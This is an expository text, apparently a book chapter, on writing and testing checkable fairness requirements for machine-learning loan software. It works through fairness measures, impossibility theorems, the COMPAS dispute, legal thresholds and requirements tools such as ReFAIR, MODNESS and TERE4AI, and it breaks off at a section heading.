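In one of their examples, six people apply for a subsidy. Two need 10 units, two need 20 and two need 30. If everyone receives 20, the outcome passes a test of equality, which requires equal amounts. It fails a test of equity, which requires that everyone receive at least what they need, because two people are 10 units short. If everyone receives exactly what they need, the outcome passes the equity test and fails the equality test. The 20-item limit raises the same issue, since a family of six needs more food than someone who lives alone.

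The (s, p, r) rules could control the system, and a measure of this kind could be used to check the results. A bank would need both. Its right of appeal fits the (s, p, r) form easily. When a refused applicant appeals, the system adds the case to a loan officer's queue, which uses the officer's time as a resource. If the bank also promises decisions within two days, the rules would show that the two policies may conflict, because both need the officer's time.

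Equal approval rates are harder to express in this form because they depend on decisions about many people. The bank could write a rule that alerts a manager when the gap for the past quarter exceeds two percentage points. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), which examines how to monitor fairness while a system runs, finds that this kind of check is easy for a finite series of decisions but impossible for an endless one without assumptions about how the environment will change. Even the quarterly alert needs a formula for the gap, which the (s, p, r) form does not supply.

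## Choosing a fairness measure

The quarterly alert needs a formula for the gap between groups. We can compare possible formulas using an invented example with 1,000 loan applicants in each of two groups. In group 1, 800 would repay, and in group 2, 600 would. In both groups, the system approves 90% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
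| Would repay, approved | 720 | 540 |
| Would repay, refused | 80 | 60 |
| Would not repay, approved | 40 | 80 |
| Would not repay, refused | 160 | 320 |

The system satisfies equalized odds because the approval rate for good borrowers is the same in both groups, as is the rate for bad borrowers. It fails demographic parity because it approves 760 people in group 1 (76%) and 620 in group 2 (62%). It also fails predictive parity, since 94.7% of approved applicants in group 1 repay, compared with 87.1% in group 2.

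### Decision trees for measures

Some researchers have drawn decision trees that lead from questions about the setting to a recommended measure. *Understanding Fairness Requirements for ML-based Software* (Baresi, Criscuolo and Ghezzi, 2023) presents one that covers 12 measures. The first question is whether past knowledge is relevant. For a lender, that would mean the records of who repaid. Users who answer no get measures based on the predictions and on attributes that may legitimately affect those predictions. Users who answer yes say whether they care about wrong predictions, correct ones or both. If they care about wrong ones, they choose between positive and negative predictions (for a lender, approvals and refusals) and decide how conservative the decisions should be.

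Baresi and colleagues offered only a preliminary assessment of their tree. Criscuolo, Martinenghi and Huang added seven causal measures to it in *Reconciling Statistical and Causal Metrics of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025). These measures concern why outcomes differ as well as whether they do. Using them requires a diagram of causes and effects, and several diagrams may fit the same data equally well. Criscuolo and colleagues acknowledge that the larger tree still needs testing in real settings.

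The better-known fairness tree belongs to Aequitas, a free program for auditing models. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) report in *Aequitas* that they gave the program to data scientists and policymakers before releasing it. Both groups complained that they could not tell which of its many measures suited their problem, so the researchers designed the tree with policymakers' help. They wrote it from the decision maker's point of view, so a loan applicant might well answer its questions differently.

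### The lending case in the Aequitas tree

*The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide from Amsterdam to checking models for bias, sets out the questions in full. Suppose they are answered by the bank's manager who decided that good borrowers from every ethnic group should have equal approval rates.

| Question | Manager's answer | Value judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Should the system be fair in whom it selects or in the errors it makes? | Errors | Yes |
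| Can the bank trust the labels, here the records of who repaid? | Yes | Partly |
| Do the decisions help people or punish them? | Help | Partly |
| Can the bank help most people in need or only a small fraction? | Most | No |
| Among whom should wrong refusals be equally common? | People who would repay | Yes |

The path ends at equal false negative rates, also called equal opportunity, which means refusing the same share of good borrowers in each group. The system passes because it refuses 10% of good borrowers in both groups.

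If the manager had chosen selection at the first question, they would next have had to decide whether to select equal numbers or equal proportions from each group, which is also a value judgement. *The Fairness Handbook* links demographic parity to the belief either that the groups are equal whatever the data show or that they should be equal. Repayment records might count against the first belief but cannot refute the second.

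Whether to trust the labels is partly a factual question, because the bank can check its records for errors. But if group 2 repaid less often because the bank used to charge it more interest, the records could be accurate and someone would still have to decide whether to hold those defaults against today's applicants. A manager who did not trust the labels would choose counterfactual fairness.

A loan usually helps the borrower, though one that the borrower cannot repay may do harm. Which error to measure also depends on what the software predicts. If it predicts default, a positive prediction leads to a refusal, which looks like a punishment. Refusing a borrower who would have repaid is then a false positive, though it would be a false negative if the software predicted repayment. A team that overlooks this difference will measure the wrong error.

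The last question has three possible answers, which give three different verdicts on the same 140 wrong refusals:

- **Everyone in the group:** wrongly refused good borrowers make up 8% of group 1 and 6% of group 2.
- **People whom the system refuses:** 33% of those refused in group 1 would have repaid (80 of 240), compared with 16% in group 2 (60 of 380).
- **People who would repay:** the system refuses 10% in each group.

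By the second measure, group 1 is worse off, even though it gets more loans. The tree therefore organizes the value judgements, but its users still have to make them. In *What is the Fairness Tree?*, an online version, Lingwei Cheng advises users who are stuck on a question to follow both branches and pick the measure they like better. That is a reasonable way to think about the options, but a bank that already knew its results could pick a measure its system passes. It would be safer to answer the questions with applicants before seeing any results. *The Fairness Handbook* recommends discussing simulated outcomes with stakeholders, including a representative sample of the people affected.

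Teams should copy a measure's formula as well as its name, because the same name can refer to different quantities. *The Fairness Handbook* labels its formula for the approval rate "Positive Predictive Value", which is the usual name for the quantity used in predictive parity.

### Why the measures conflict

The bank might hope that a better system would satisfy every measure. The table below compares the original system with two alternatives, with group 1's figure first.

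| | Original | Stricter in group 2 | Equal approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and would repay | 720 / 540 | 720 / 540 | 540 / 540 |
| Approved and would not repay | 40 / 80 | 40 / 30 | 60 / 60 |
| Share of good borrowers approved | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 67.5% / 90% |
| Share of bad borrowers approved | 20% / 20% | 20% / 7.5% | 30% / 15% |
| Approval rate | 76% / 62% | 76% / 57% | 60% / 60% |
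| Share of approved who repay | 94.7% / 87.1% | 94.7% / 94.7% | 90% / 90% |

The stricter system achieves predictive parity by approving fewer bad borrowers in group 2, which violates equalized odds and widens the gap in approval rates. The third system achieves both demographic parity and predictive parity, but it refuses almost a third of the good borrowers in group 1.

An identity in Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why predictive parity and equalized odds pull apart. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, here the share who would repay. $TPR$ is the share of these people whom the system approves, $FPR$ is the share of the others whom it approves, and $PPV$ is the share of approved applicants who repay. In a group of $n$ people, the system approves $TPR \cdot p \cdot n$ good borrowers and $FPR \cdot (1-p) \cdot n$ bad ones, so

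$$PPV = \frac{TPR \cdot p}{TPR \cdot p + FPR \cdot (1-p)}$$

Dividing the approved applicants who do not repay by those who do gives

$$\frac{1-PPV}{PPV} = \frac{FPR \cdot (1-p)}{TPR \cdot p}$$

Solving for $FPR$, and writing $1-FNR$ for $TPR$, produces the identity:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

If two groups have the same $PPV$ and the same $FNR$ but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the original system, the first factor is 4 for group 1 and 1.5 for group 2. The false positive rate can be 20% in both groups only because the second factor offsets this difference, so predictive parity fails.

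Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. A group's approval rate is $TPR \cdot p + FPR \cdot (1-p)$. When $TPR$ and $FPR$ are the same in both groups, the gap in approval rates is

$$(p_1 - p_2)(TPR - FPR) = 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.14$$

The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the system approves bad borrowers as readily as good ones. Bargh (2026) analyses this conflict in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* and urges teams to compare base rates before they require demographic parity.

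Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores, such as an estimated probability of repayment. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
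- **Balance for the negative class:** people who would not repay also have the same average score in both groups.

A score can satisfy all three only if it is possible to predict perfectly who will repay, or if the groups have equal base rates. The reason is short. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate $p$. Let $x$ be the average score of people who would repay and $y$ the average score of the others. The balance conditions make $x$ and $y$ the same in both groups, so for each group

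$$p = p\,x + (1-p)\,y, \quad \text{or} \quad p\,(1-x) = (1-p)\,y$$

If the two base rates differ and both lie between 0 and 1, this is possible only when $x=1$ and $y=0$, which is perfect prediction. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, so the bank could not avoid the conflict by going back to having its loan officers do the scoring.

### COMPAS as two refinements of one goal

Chouldechova used the identity to explain the dispute over the COMPAS risk scores. The data cover 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. *Bias and fairness of ML models*, a set of teaching materials, gives these error rates:

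| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but labelled high risk | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Labelled high risk, but did not reoffend | 37% | 41% |

Both sides would presumably have agreed that COMPAS should treat Black and white defendants fairly. ProPublica took this to require equal error rates, which COMPAS fails to achieve, as the first two rows show. Northpointe took it to require predictive parity, which COMPAS comes close to achieving, as the third row shows. Each side verified its own requirement correctly, so the dispute was about validation, or which requirement better captured the goal of fairness.

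The two sides could have given the same answers in the Aequitas tree until the last question. Both were concerned with errors and relied on records of reoffending, and a high-risk label can lead to punishment. They would then have disagreed about whether errors should be equally common among people who do not reoffend or among people the program labels high risk. *Fairness*, a chapter of a machine-learning textbook, calls such a choice "inherently political" and advises teams to justify it.

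Northpointe could not have ended the dispute with small improvements to the program. If $PPV$ and $FNR$ had been equal for both groups, the identity implies that the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. In KAOS, a goal model with both requirements as sub-goals would fail the consistency condition, because together they contradict the domain facts that base rates differ and that nobody can predict reoffending perfectly.

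The effect of unequal error rates depends on what the court does with the label. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone labelled high risk a longer sentence. If the label added one year, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average 0.22 years (nearly three months) longer than their white counterparts. But some courts use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, and in those courts a high-risk label may be a benefit.

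The base rates may also be inaccurate. Records of reoffending usually count arrests, and *Fairness* points out that police find more crime where they look harder for it. If they watched Black neighbourhoods more closely, part of the gap between 51% and 39% would come from policing, not behaviour. The identity would still hold for the recorded figures, but neither party's test would show how the program treated people who had actually reoffended.

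### Satisfying several measures approximately

One reply to the impossibility results is that exact equality is unnecessary. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) presents evidence that practitioners can pursue several measures at once, for several groups and without losing accuracy, and concludes that the theorem is "not a rigid barrier". Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that even approximate versions of their three conditions require nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The two findings are compatible because whether several measures can be met together depends on how large a gap counts as approximately equal.

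If the base rates in the lending example were 62% and 60%, with the same error rates, the gap in approval rates would be 1.4 percentage points and the gap in predictive value about 0.9, so the system would satisfy every measure to within two points. With the actual base rates of 80% and 60%, the gap in approval rates is 14 points. The bank could reduce it to 9 by making both $TPR$ and $FPR$ five points higher in group 2 than in group 1, but this might widen the gap in predictive value from 7.6 points to 9.2.

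The form of the tolerance matters as much as its size. Aequitas can apply the 80% rule to any measure, counting a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair. The original lending system then passes every measure, with a ratio of 0.82 for approval rates and 0.92 for predictive values. But the same decisions fail if the bank compares refusals instead of approvals, where the ratio is 1.58 (38% to 24%), or the shares of approved applicants who default, where it is about 2.5 (12.9% to 5.3%). A claim to satisfy several measures approximately therefore means little unless the bank says which rates it compared.

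This can happen in real audits too. Saleiro and colleagues audited a model that chose 150 people to help from about 400,000 who had repeatedly been through the criminal justice system. They decided that comparing false negative rates was inappropriate, presumably because a programme that small misses nearly everyone who needs help in every group, so the ratio between groups is always close to 1. They looked instead at the people not chosen and found that 5.6% of African Americans and 3.5% of white people would have needed help. The city's existing method was more biased, which suggests that a bank should also measure the decisions its software will replace.

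### Binns on individual and group fairness

Individual fairness also seems to conflict with group measures. If an employer adjusts a model to select equal shares of men and women, a rejected man may complain that a woman with similar qualifications got an interview. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) traces such complaints to unstated assumptions rather than a conflict of principle. Sothilingam and Yu modelled the admissions case from this paper.

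Defining similarity means deciding which differences between people should count, which involves the same judgements about disadvantage that lead people to support group measures. For example, a college might believe that discrimination lowers the SAT scores of applicants from one group by 100 points. It could then treat a score of 1500 in that group as similar to 1600 in the other, and an individual measure would correct for the disadvantage.

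The argument works for the broader version of individual fairness but not for the narrower one, which requires the same decision for applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic. Adding points for one group breaks that rule. The argument also doesn't affect the theorems about group measures. A bank could add points to the credit scores of people it once overcharged, but their repayment rate might still differ from that of other borrowers, and the bank would have to decide who should bear the cost of any extra defaults.

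Binns also distinguishes individual fairness from individual justice, the idea that a decision maker should judge each person's case on its own. A model cannot do this, because it gives the same result to everyone with the same data. The bank therefore has a good reason to keep the right of appeal to a loan officer, whichever measure it chooses.

### Changing the base rates

The theorems treat base rates as fixed, but people may behave differently when the rewards change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and predictive parity can both hold in that case. The designer first equalizes the error rates, then adjusts what people stand to gain or lose until both groups have the same base rate. If good behaviour is generally harder for one group, this works only when that group stands to gain or lose more from the decision.

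A bank might, for example, offer group 2 cheaper loans, which would be easier to repay. But the manager also promised everyone the same prices, so the conflict would then be over loan terms instead of error rates. Some applicants might prefer this, especially if the bank's past prices helped cause the difference between the groups.

Changing only the data is less promising. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites research by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. The groups then appeared to be at parity on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

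### Why a longer checklist does not certify fairness

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the impossibility results. It covers three properties of a score: the same distribution in both groups, the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning in both groups. When base rates differ, no score can have two of these properties unless it is useless or perfect.

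This is consistent with the third lending system, which satisfied both demographic parity and predictive parity, because predictive parity concerns only the people the system approves. Among those it refuses, 65% of group 1 would have repaid, compared with only 15% of group 2.

Their main theorem concerns checklists of any finite length, where each criterion compares the groups' averages on some function of the data. If the groups' data differ at all, a system can pass every comparison on the list and fail another that isn't on it, even when the base rates are equal. Adding well-chosen criteria reduces the largest difference that could go undetected, but never to zero.

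The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because it counts any difference between the groups as a possible failure. If one group tends to apply on Mondays and the other on Fridays, some criterion will detect it, though hardly anyone would call that unfair. People still have to decide which comparisons matter. Matsui Smola and Smola also show that approximate fairness is possible, but it reduces predictive power, and the loss grows with the difference in base rates.

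A bank would therefore do better to require its system to pass one measure and publish the results for the others than to require it to pass as many as possible. Applicants who would have chosen a different measure could then see how the system performs on it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* similarly reports gaps in both demographic parity and equalized odds for every case it evaluates, because a single measure can hide the trade-off.

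## Writing a fairness requirement that can be checked

The bank's measure requires the software to approve the same share of every ethnic group among applicants who would repay. A tester can't apply this measure yet because it doesn't specify whose applications to count, which records to use or how far apart the approval rates may be.

### Eight things to settle

The list from Ramadan and colleagues covers the people protected, the protected characteristics, the attributes whose use is justified and the notion of fairness. A checkable requirement needs four more items:

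- **The limit:** the largest gap the bank will accept.
- **The data and period:** the records on which the tester calculates the gap, and how often the tester repeats the calculation.
- **The rule for a pass:** what counts as passing when the result is uncertain or a group is very small.
- **The owner:** the person who answers for the requirement and has to act if the system fails.

Engineers already write down several of these details for other qualities, such as accuracy. *A Framework for Managing Quality Requirements for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2024) includes a template with fields for the measurement, the target, the part of the system concerned, the source of the requirement and the person responsible. In its worked example, a lane-detection model for a self-driving car, the description is only "high accuracy", but the other fields specify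 an F-score of at least 99.99999%.

The template has no field for the test data, but it needs one. The target in the example is so high that the model would fail after a single error unless the test also contained about five million correct detections, so the result would depend largely on the size of the test.

Habibullah and colleagues showed the template to five practitioners, three of whom thought it would take too long to fill in for every requirement. The time matters less for fairness requirements, because a bank will have only a handful of them and each may affect thousands of applicants.

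Including fairness in a template does not guarantee that anyone will write the requirement. Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski (2025), in *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements*, use a hiring platform as an example. They list fairness as a concern when training the model, but their sample entries cover legal compliance, explanations and robustness, with none for fairness. An engineer quoted in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) did write a fairness requirement, which says a model should "consistently predict the traffic level across all road types", but a tester would still have to ask what "consistently" means.

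Such gaps arise partly because no single person knows enough to fill in every item. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026) attributes underspecified and unverifiable requirements to knowledge about fairness being scattered across law, ethics and engineering. At the bank, a lawyer would have to help specify the permitted attributes, a statistician the rule for a pass, and applicants the notion of fairness.

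### The loan sentence rewritten

The original sentence asked the system to treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". Here is one way to rewrite it, using the manager's decisions so far and some invented details:

> **Requirement F1.** Among applicants who would repay, the loan software must recommend approval at rates that differ by at most two percentage points between any two ethnic groups. An *applicant* is anyone who submits a completed application for a personal loan, and each person on a joint application counts separately. An applicant *would repay* if no payment is more than 90 days late in the first 24 months. *Ethnic groups* are the categories in the national census, and applicants state their own group on a voluntary form that loan officers never see. The software may use income, existing debts and repayment history, even if these lead it to approve fewer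 people from some groups. It may not use ethnicity or postcode. Before launch, the tester runs the software on the applications for all personal loans that the bank made in 2023, then repeats the test every year on the latest full year of loans that have run for 24 months. The software passes if the measured gap between every pair of groups is at most two points. If a group includes fewer than 1,000 people who repaid, the tester reports its result as "not shown", which does not count as a pass. The head of consumer lending is responsible for this requirement, publishes every result, and suspends the software if it fails.

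This is much longer than the original, and it lets the software consider whether an applicant can afford the loan. Anyone who wanted the original to protect poor applicants of every ethnicity would need a separate requirement, because F1 does not do this.

Some choices in F1 are conventions, meaning people would accept a different option as long as everyone used the same one. Others are value judgements, because they affect who gains and who loses.

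| Choice in F1 | Kind of choice |
|---|---|
| Count only completed applications | Value judgement, since it leaves out people who give up on the form |
| Count joint applicants separately | Convention |
| Protect ethnicity | Value judgement, within what the law requires |
| Use census categories | Mostly convention, though people dispute the categories |
| Permit income but not postcode | Value judgement |
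| Compare people who would repay | Value judgement |
| Set the limit at two points | Value judgement about the rough size, convention about the exact figure |
| Define repayment by 90 days and 24 months | Convention |
| Use loans from 2023 | Convention, plus an assumption about the facts |
| Ignore the margin of error | Value judgement |
| Make the head of lending the owner | Convention, but the duty to suspend the software is a value judgement |

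The 90-day definition is a convention, but it can affect the verdict. If people in one group often pay late but nearly always pay in the end, the definition removes many of them from the comparison. The tester can check whether this matters by repeating the calculation with 60 and 120 days. If the verdict changes, the bank should treat the definition as a value judgement and take it back to the stakeholders.

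#### The software and the loan officers

F1 covers the software's recommendations, but the manager promised equal rates for the bank's decisions. If the bank wants its final decisions to stay within two points as well, it needs a tighter limit on the software. Suppose the software recommends 75% of good borrowers in one group and 73% in another. If officers accept 98% of the recommendations for the first group, they must accept at least 97.9% for the second, so their acceptance rates can hardly differ. If the software's limit were one point, and it recommended 75% and 74%, an acceptance rate of 96.6% for the second group would be enough.

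#### What the 2023 loans leave out

The test data include only people whom the bank approved in 2023. If loan officers held one group to a higher standard that year, the borrowers from that group in the data will be unusually strong. The new software will then approve most of them, and the test may show no gap even if the software turns away ordinary good borrowers from the same group.

F1 therefore depends on the assumption that the good borrowers the bank refused in 2023 resembled those it approved. The bank should write this down with its other domain assumptions. It could also test the assumption by lending to a small random sample of applicants whom the software would refuse, though it would lose money on some of those loans.

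#### Who bears the uncertainty

Suppose the 2023 data contain 10,000 good borrowers from the largest group and 1,000 from a smaller one, and the software approves about 90% of them. Chance alone can move the measured gap by nearly two points in either direction. Software with a true gap of three points would pass F1 about 18% of the time.

A stricter rule would require the measured gap plus its 95% margin of error to stay within two points. This protects applicants better, but with these numbers even software with no true gap would pass only about one time in 25. If the smaller group contained about 3,100 good borrowers, such software would pass four times in five. The bank could reach that number by combining several years of loans. Otherwise it has to decide, as a matter of policy rather than statistics, whether applicants or the bank should bear the risk of a wrong verdict.

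### Where numerical limits come from

The two-point limit is invented, and a bank would probably prefer to take its figure from a law or a standard. The best-known candidate is the American 80% rule, also called the four-fifths rule. A panel on employment testing in California drew it up in 1971, and federal agencies included it in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The guidelines treat it as a rule of thumb. A gap small enough to pass the rule can still count as evidence of discrimination if it is statistically and practically significant. If the data cover very few people, even a gap that fails the rule may not count.

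A ratio also differs from a fixed limit in percentage points because the gap it allows grows with the approval rate. If a bank approves 90% of one group, the four-fifths rule lets it approve as few as 72% of another, a gap of 18 points. If it approves 5% of the first group, the rule allows a gap of one point.

#### The American guidelines in 2026

The Uniform Guidelines are losing their official support. In April 2026 the National Law Review reported that the website of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, no longer included the agency's guidance on AI hiring tools. In June the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which issues legal opinions for the Justice Department, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the guidelines, was unconstitutional. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured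 employers to discriminate by race.

Former leaders of the EEOC dispute this. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the ban on disparate impact as enforceable without seeing a constitutional conflict. They also object to the opinion's view that selection procedures are "presumptively job-related", a presumption that would make the procedures harder to challenge.

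The federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules, effective 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The National Law Review reported in July that the EEOC planned to take final action on its part of the guidelines in November and make the change effective in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

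Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal the Civil Rights Act. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact because they will still be liable for it. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Burrows similarly argues that the legal test for any screening tool is still whether it measures what the job requires.

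The guidelines concern employment, so they never set a limit for lending. But a bank's requirement worded only as "comply with the four-fifths rule" becomes unclear if the agencies withdraw the guidelines. It is safer to write the formula and the number into the requirement, and to record the law or guideline separately as the source.

#### New York City and the technical standards

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, specifies a calculation but sets no limit on the result. Employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check it every year and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

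The city's rules list the groups to compare, including combinations of sex and ethnicity, and let the auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. An employer whose tool selects one group half as often as another can comply with the law by publishing that figure, though it may be liable under other laws. The 2% rule is similar to the minimum group size in F1, but it can hide results for the smallest minorities. Under F1, the report marks those results as "not shown".

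Technical standards don't provide the number either. IEEE 7003, a 2024 standard on algorithmic bias, describes how a team should identify the people affected, examine its data and document its decisions about bias. ISO/IEC TS 12791, also from 2024, describes ways to treat unwanted bias in machine-learning systems that classify cases or predict quantities. Neither sets a maximum gap for all systems, and a limit that is right for a loan is unlikely to suit a cancer test.

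#### The EU's AI Act

EU non-discrimination law has no fixed threshold, and the AI Act of 2024 does not add one. The Act classifies software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers of this software must examine their data for possible bias and take appropriate steps to prevent or reduce it, but the Act lets them choose the fairness measure and limit. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so a bank should confirm the current date before planning its work.

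The Act does affect the data that F1 needs. Ramadan and colleagues point out that under EU law, providers are expected to audit high-risk systems for discrimination, but the EU's data-protection law prohibits most collection of sensitive data such as ethnicity. Article 10(5) of the AI Act allows a narrow exception when such data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A bank that relies on the exception should say so in the requirement, because its tester can't calculate the gap without those data.

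No law or standard sets the limit, so the bank has to justify its own. It can express the limit as a number of people, which applicants may find easier to judge than a percentage. In a group with 5,000 good borrowers, a gap of two percentage points means that the software refuses 100 more of them than it would at the other group's approval rate.

### ReFAIR

Some researchers have built software to help with parts of this work. Ferrara, Casillo and colleagues (2024), in *ReFAIR*, describe a tool that suggests which characteristics a team should protect. Its input is a user story, a short requirement that states who wants something, what they want and why. One example is a marketer who wants to find similar customers in order to send them personalized messages. The tool works in four steps:

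1. It converts the words of the story into numbers that represent their meaning.
2. A classifier picks the most likely field of use from a list of 34, here finance and marketing.
3. Another classifier picks the machine-learning tasks that the story may involve from a list of 25. Clustering, which groups similar customers, is one of them.
4. The tool looks up the sensitive characteristics linked to that field and those tasks, and recommends the ones that both have in common.

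For the marketer, the output is activity, age, gender, geography, race and sex.

The links come from a catalogue of more than 250 datasets that researchers have used to study fairness. A characteristic that they rarely studied can therefore be missing even if the law protects it. For example, the marketer's list omits religion and marital status, which the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects in lending. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that the tool does not account for laws and intend it to assist engineers, not replace them.

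In testing, ReFAIR recommended exactly the expected characteristics for 11,969 of 12,401 user stories generated with ChatGPT, or about 97%. But the expected answers came from the same catalogue that the tool uses. The result therefore shows that ReFAIR can recognise the field and the tasks in a story, but gives little evidence about whether its recommendations are the right ones.

Practitioners who did not know where the stories came from rated a sample of 375 at about four out of five or higher for realism, clarity and usefulness. Ferrara and colleagues also asked 20 machine-learning engineers to write requirements and collected 119. The researchers had no correct answers to compare with the tool's output, so they could not calculate its accuracy. But they noticed that engineers who were unfamiliar with a field wrote vaguer stories, which the tool handled less well. This is a drawback because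 those engineers probably need the most help.

### MODNESS

MODNESS covers more of the requirement. *How Fair Are We?* (d'Aloisio, Di Sipio and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a language in which people define what they mean by bias, with a program that turns the definition into a test. One of the paper's examples is a university that wants to know whether its admissions software disadvantages women.

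Domain and legal experts first write a definition that doesn't refer to any data. In the example, the sensitive variable is gender, the good outcome is admission, and women are the group that may be at a disadvantage. A data scientist then links each of these terms to a column and a value in the university's records. Next, the team picks a measure, a target and a tolerance. It can use a standard measure or build its own from parts such as ratios and group sizes. Finally, MODNESS generates a Python program that calculates the measure and prints "Fair" or "Biased".

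The university chose demographic parity with a target of zero and a tolerance of 0.2, or 20 percentage points. Women's admission rate was 15 percentage points lower than men's, and the program printed "Fair". With the bank's tolerance of two percentage points, it would have printed "Biased" for the same decisions. The tool applies whatever tolerance the user enters, so the team still has to justify the tolerance it chooses.

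The published examples also show how errors can arise when a definition is turned into a test. One example checks whether software that recommends code libraries to programmers neglects the less popular ones. It measures the share of recommended libraries that are unpopular, with a target of 1 and a tolerance of 0.2. The generated program adds the tolerance to the target and prints "Biased" whenever the share is below 1.2. A share can't exceed 1, so no system could pass. Subtracting the tolerance would have given a sensible limit of 0.8. The measured share was 0.29, which is below both limits, so the verdict was still right.

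The printed model for COMPAS has a different error, linking the group name "white women" to the data values for white and male. This may be only a misprint, but a tester who didn't check the links would miss it. For F1, someone should test the generated program on a few invented cases with known answers, including one that should pass.

d'Aloisio and colleagues used MODNESS for five cases, from student admissions to electronic components. They compared it with two similar tools, which gave close results on the cases that all three could handle. MODNESS could also handle custom measures that the others couldn't, although it gives users less guidance on which measure to choose. The researchers have not yet tested whether lawyers or loan managers can write definitions in the language.

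MODNESS could express the groups, data, measure and limit in F1. It has no dedicated place for the owner or for the attributes the software may use, so the bank would have to keep those in the written requirement.

### What has followed the 2024 tools

Di Nucci and Palomba (2026), one of whom helped create ReFAIR, examine whole processes instead of single user stories. *Fairness as a First-Class Requirement* adapts hazard analysis, a method safety engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm, and applies it to a hiring process that combines people and AI. A tool based on a language model automates the analysis. This method suits lending better than ReFAIR does, because unfairness can arise when loan officers overrule the software. So far, the evidence comes from two focus groups, whose members found the method useful and stressed the need for people with different expertise.

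#### FairReq

Ramadan and colleagues plan a tool called FairReq to help engineers write fairness requirements. An engineer would start from a sentence template with gaps to fill. A template for the bank might read "Among [people], the [system] must [decision] at equal rates for [groups]". A glossary would define the terms, and the tool would use two knowledge graphs to suggest how to fill the gaps. One graph would hold general knowledge about fairness and the AI Act, and the other would cover a particular field, such as lending.

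FairReq could help people forget fewer items, but its template would also need fields for the limit, the data, the rule for passing and the owner, which are not on the researchers' list. Without these fields, two testers could still interpret the same well-formed sentence differently.

#### TERE4AI

Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, in *TERE4AI* (2026), start from the law. The user describes an AI system in ordinary language, and four agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 work on the description in turn:

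1. The elicitation agent extracts facts such as the system's purpose and the kinds of data it uses.
2. The analysis agent decides which of the AI Act's risk categories applies, and the process stops if the Act prohibits the system.
3. The specification agent writes requirements, each with a citation to the Act.
4. The validation agent looks for gaps and contradictions.

The last three agents consult a knowledge graph that contains the Act and the EU's ethics guidelines for AI. A language model created the 590 links between the two documents, and no legal or ethics experts have formally checked them.

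For a system that decides which emergency patients to treat first, TERE4AI produced 57 requirements and reported that they covered every applicable article. Full coverage means only that each article led to at least one requirement, not that the requirements are correct or checkable. The published example on bias requires the system to "detect, prevent, and mitigate possible biases" in its data. It cites the law but doesn't name a group, a measure or a limit, so it has much the same problem as the original loan sentence.

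Some of the published citations are also wrong. The bias requirement cites Article 10(5), points (f) and (g), but the duty is in Article 10(2). Article 10(5) is the exception for sensitive data and has no point (g). The tool places the emergency system under point 5(a) of the Act's list of high-risk uses. That point covers public benefits and services, and emergency triage is under point 5(d). In another demonstration, the tool cites Article 5(1)(c) as a ban on manipulative techniques, but that provision concerns social scoring. The researchers had replaced an earlier design partly because some of its citations were inaccurate.

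*Trustworthy Requirements Generation for EU AI Act Compliance*, a separate research plan by Siqueira de Cerqueira, proposes to compare the tool's output with that of a language model working without the graph, have legal experts review a sample, and study how developers use the tool. The project is due to end in August 2027. Until those results are available, a bank could use TERE4AI to list legal topics to consider, but a lawyer should check every citation, and the bank would have to write a requirement such as F1 itself.

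## Testing whether the system meets the requirement

A tester who runs F1 on the bank's records gets a few percentages, which would have been slightly different with another year's applicants. The bank therefore needs a rule for results near the limit before anyone can declare a pass or a fail.

### When the numbers settle the question

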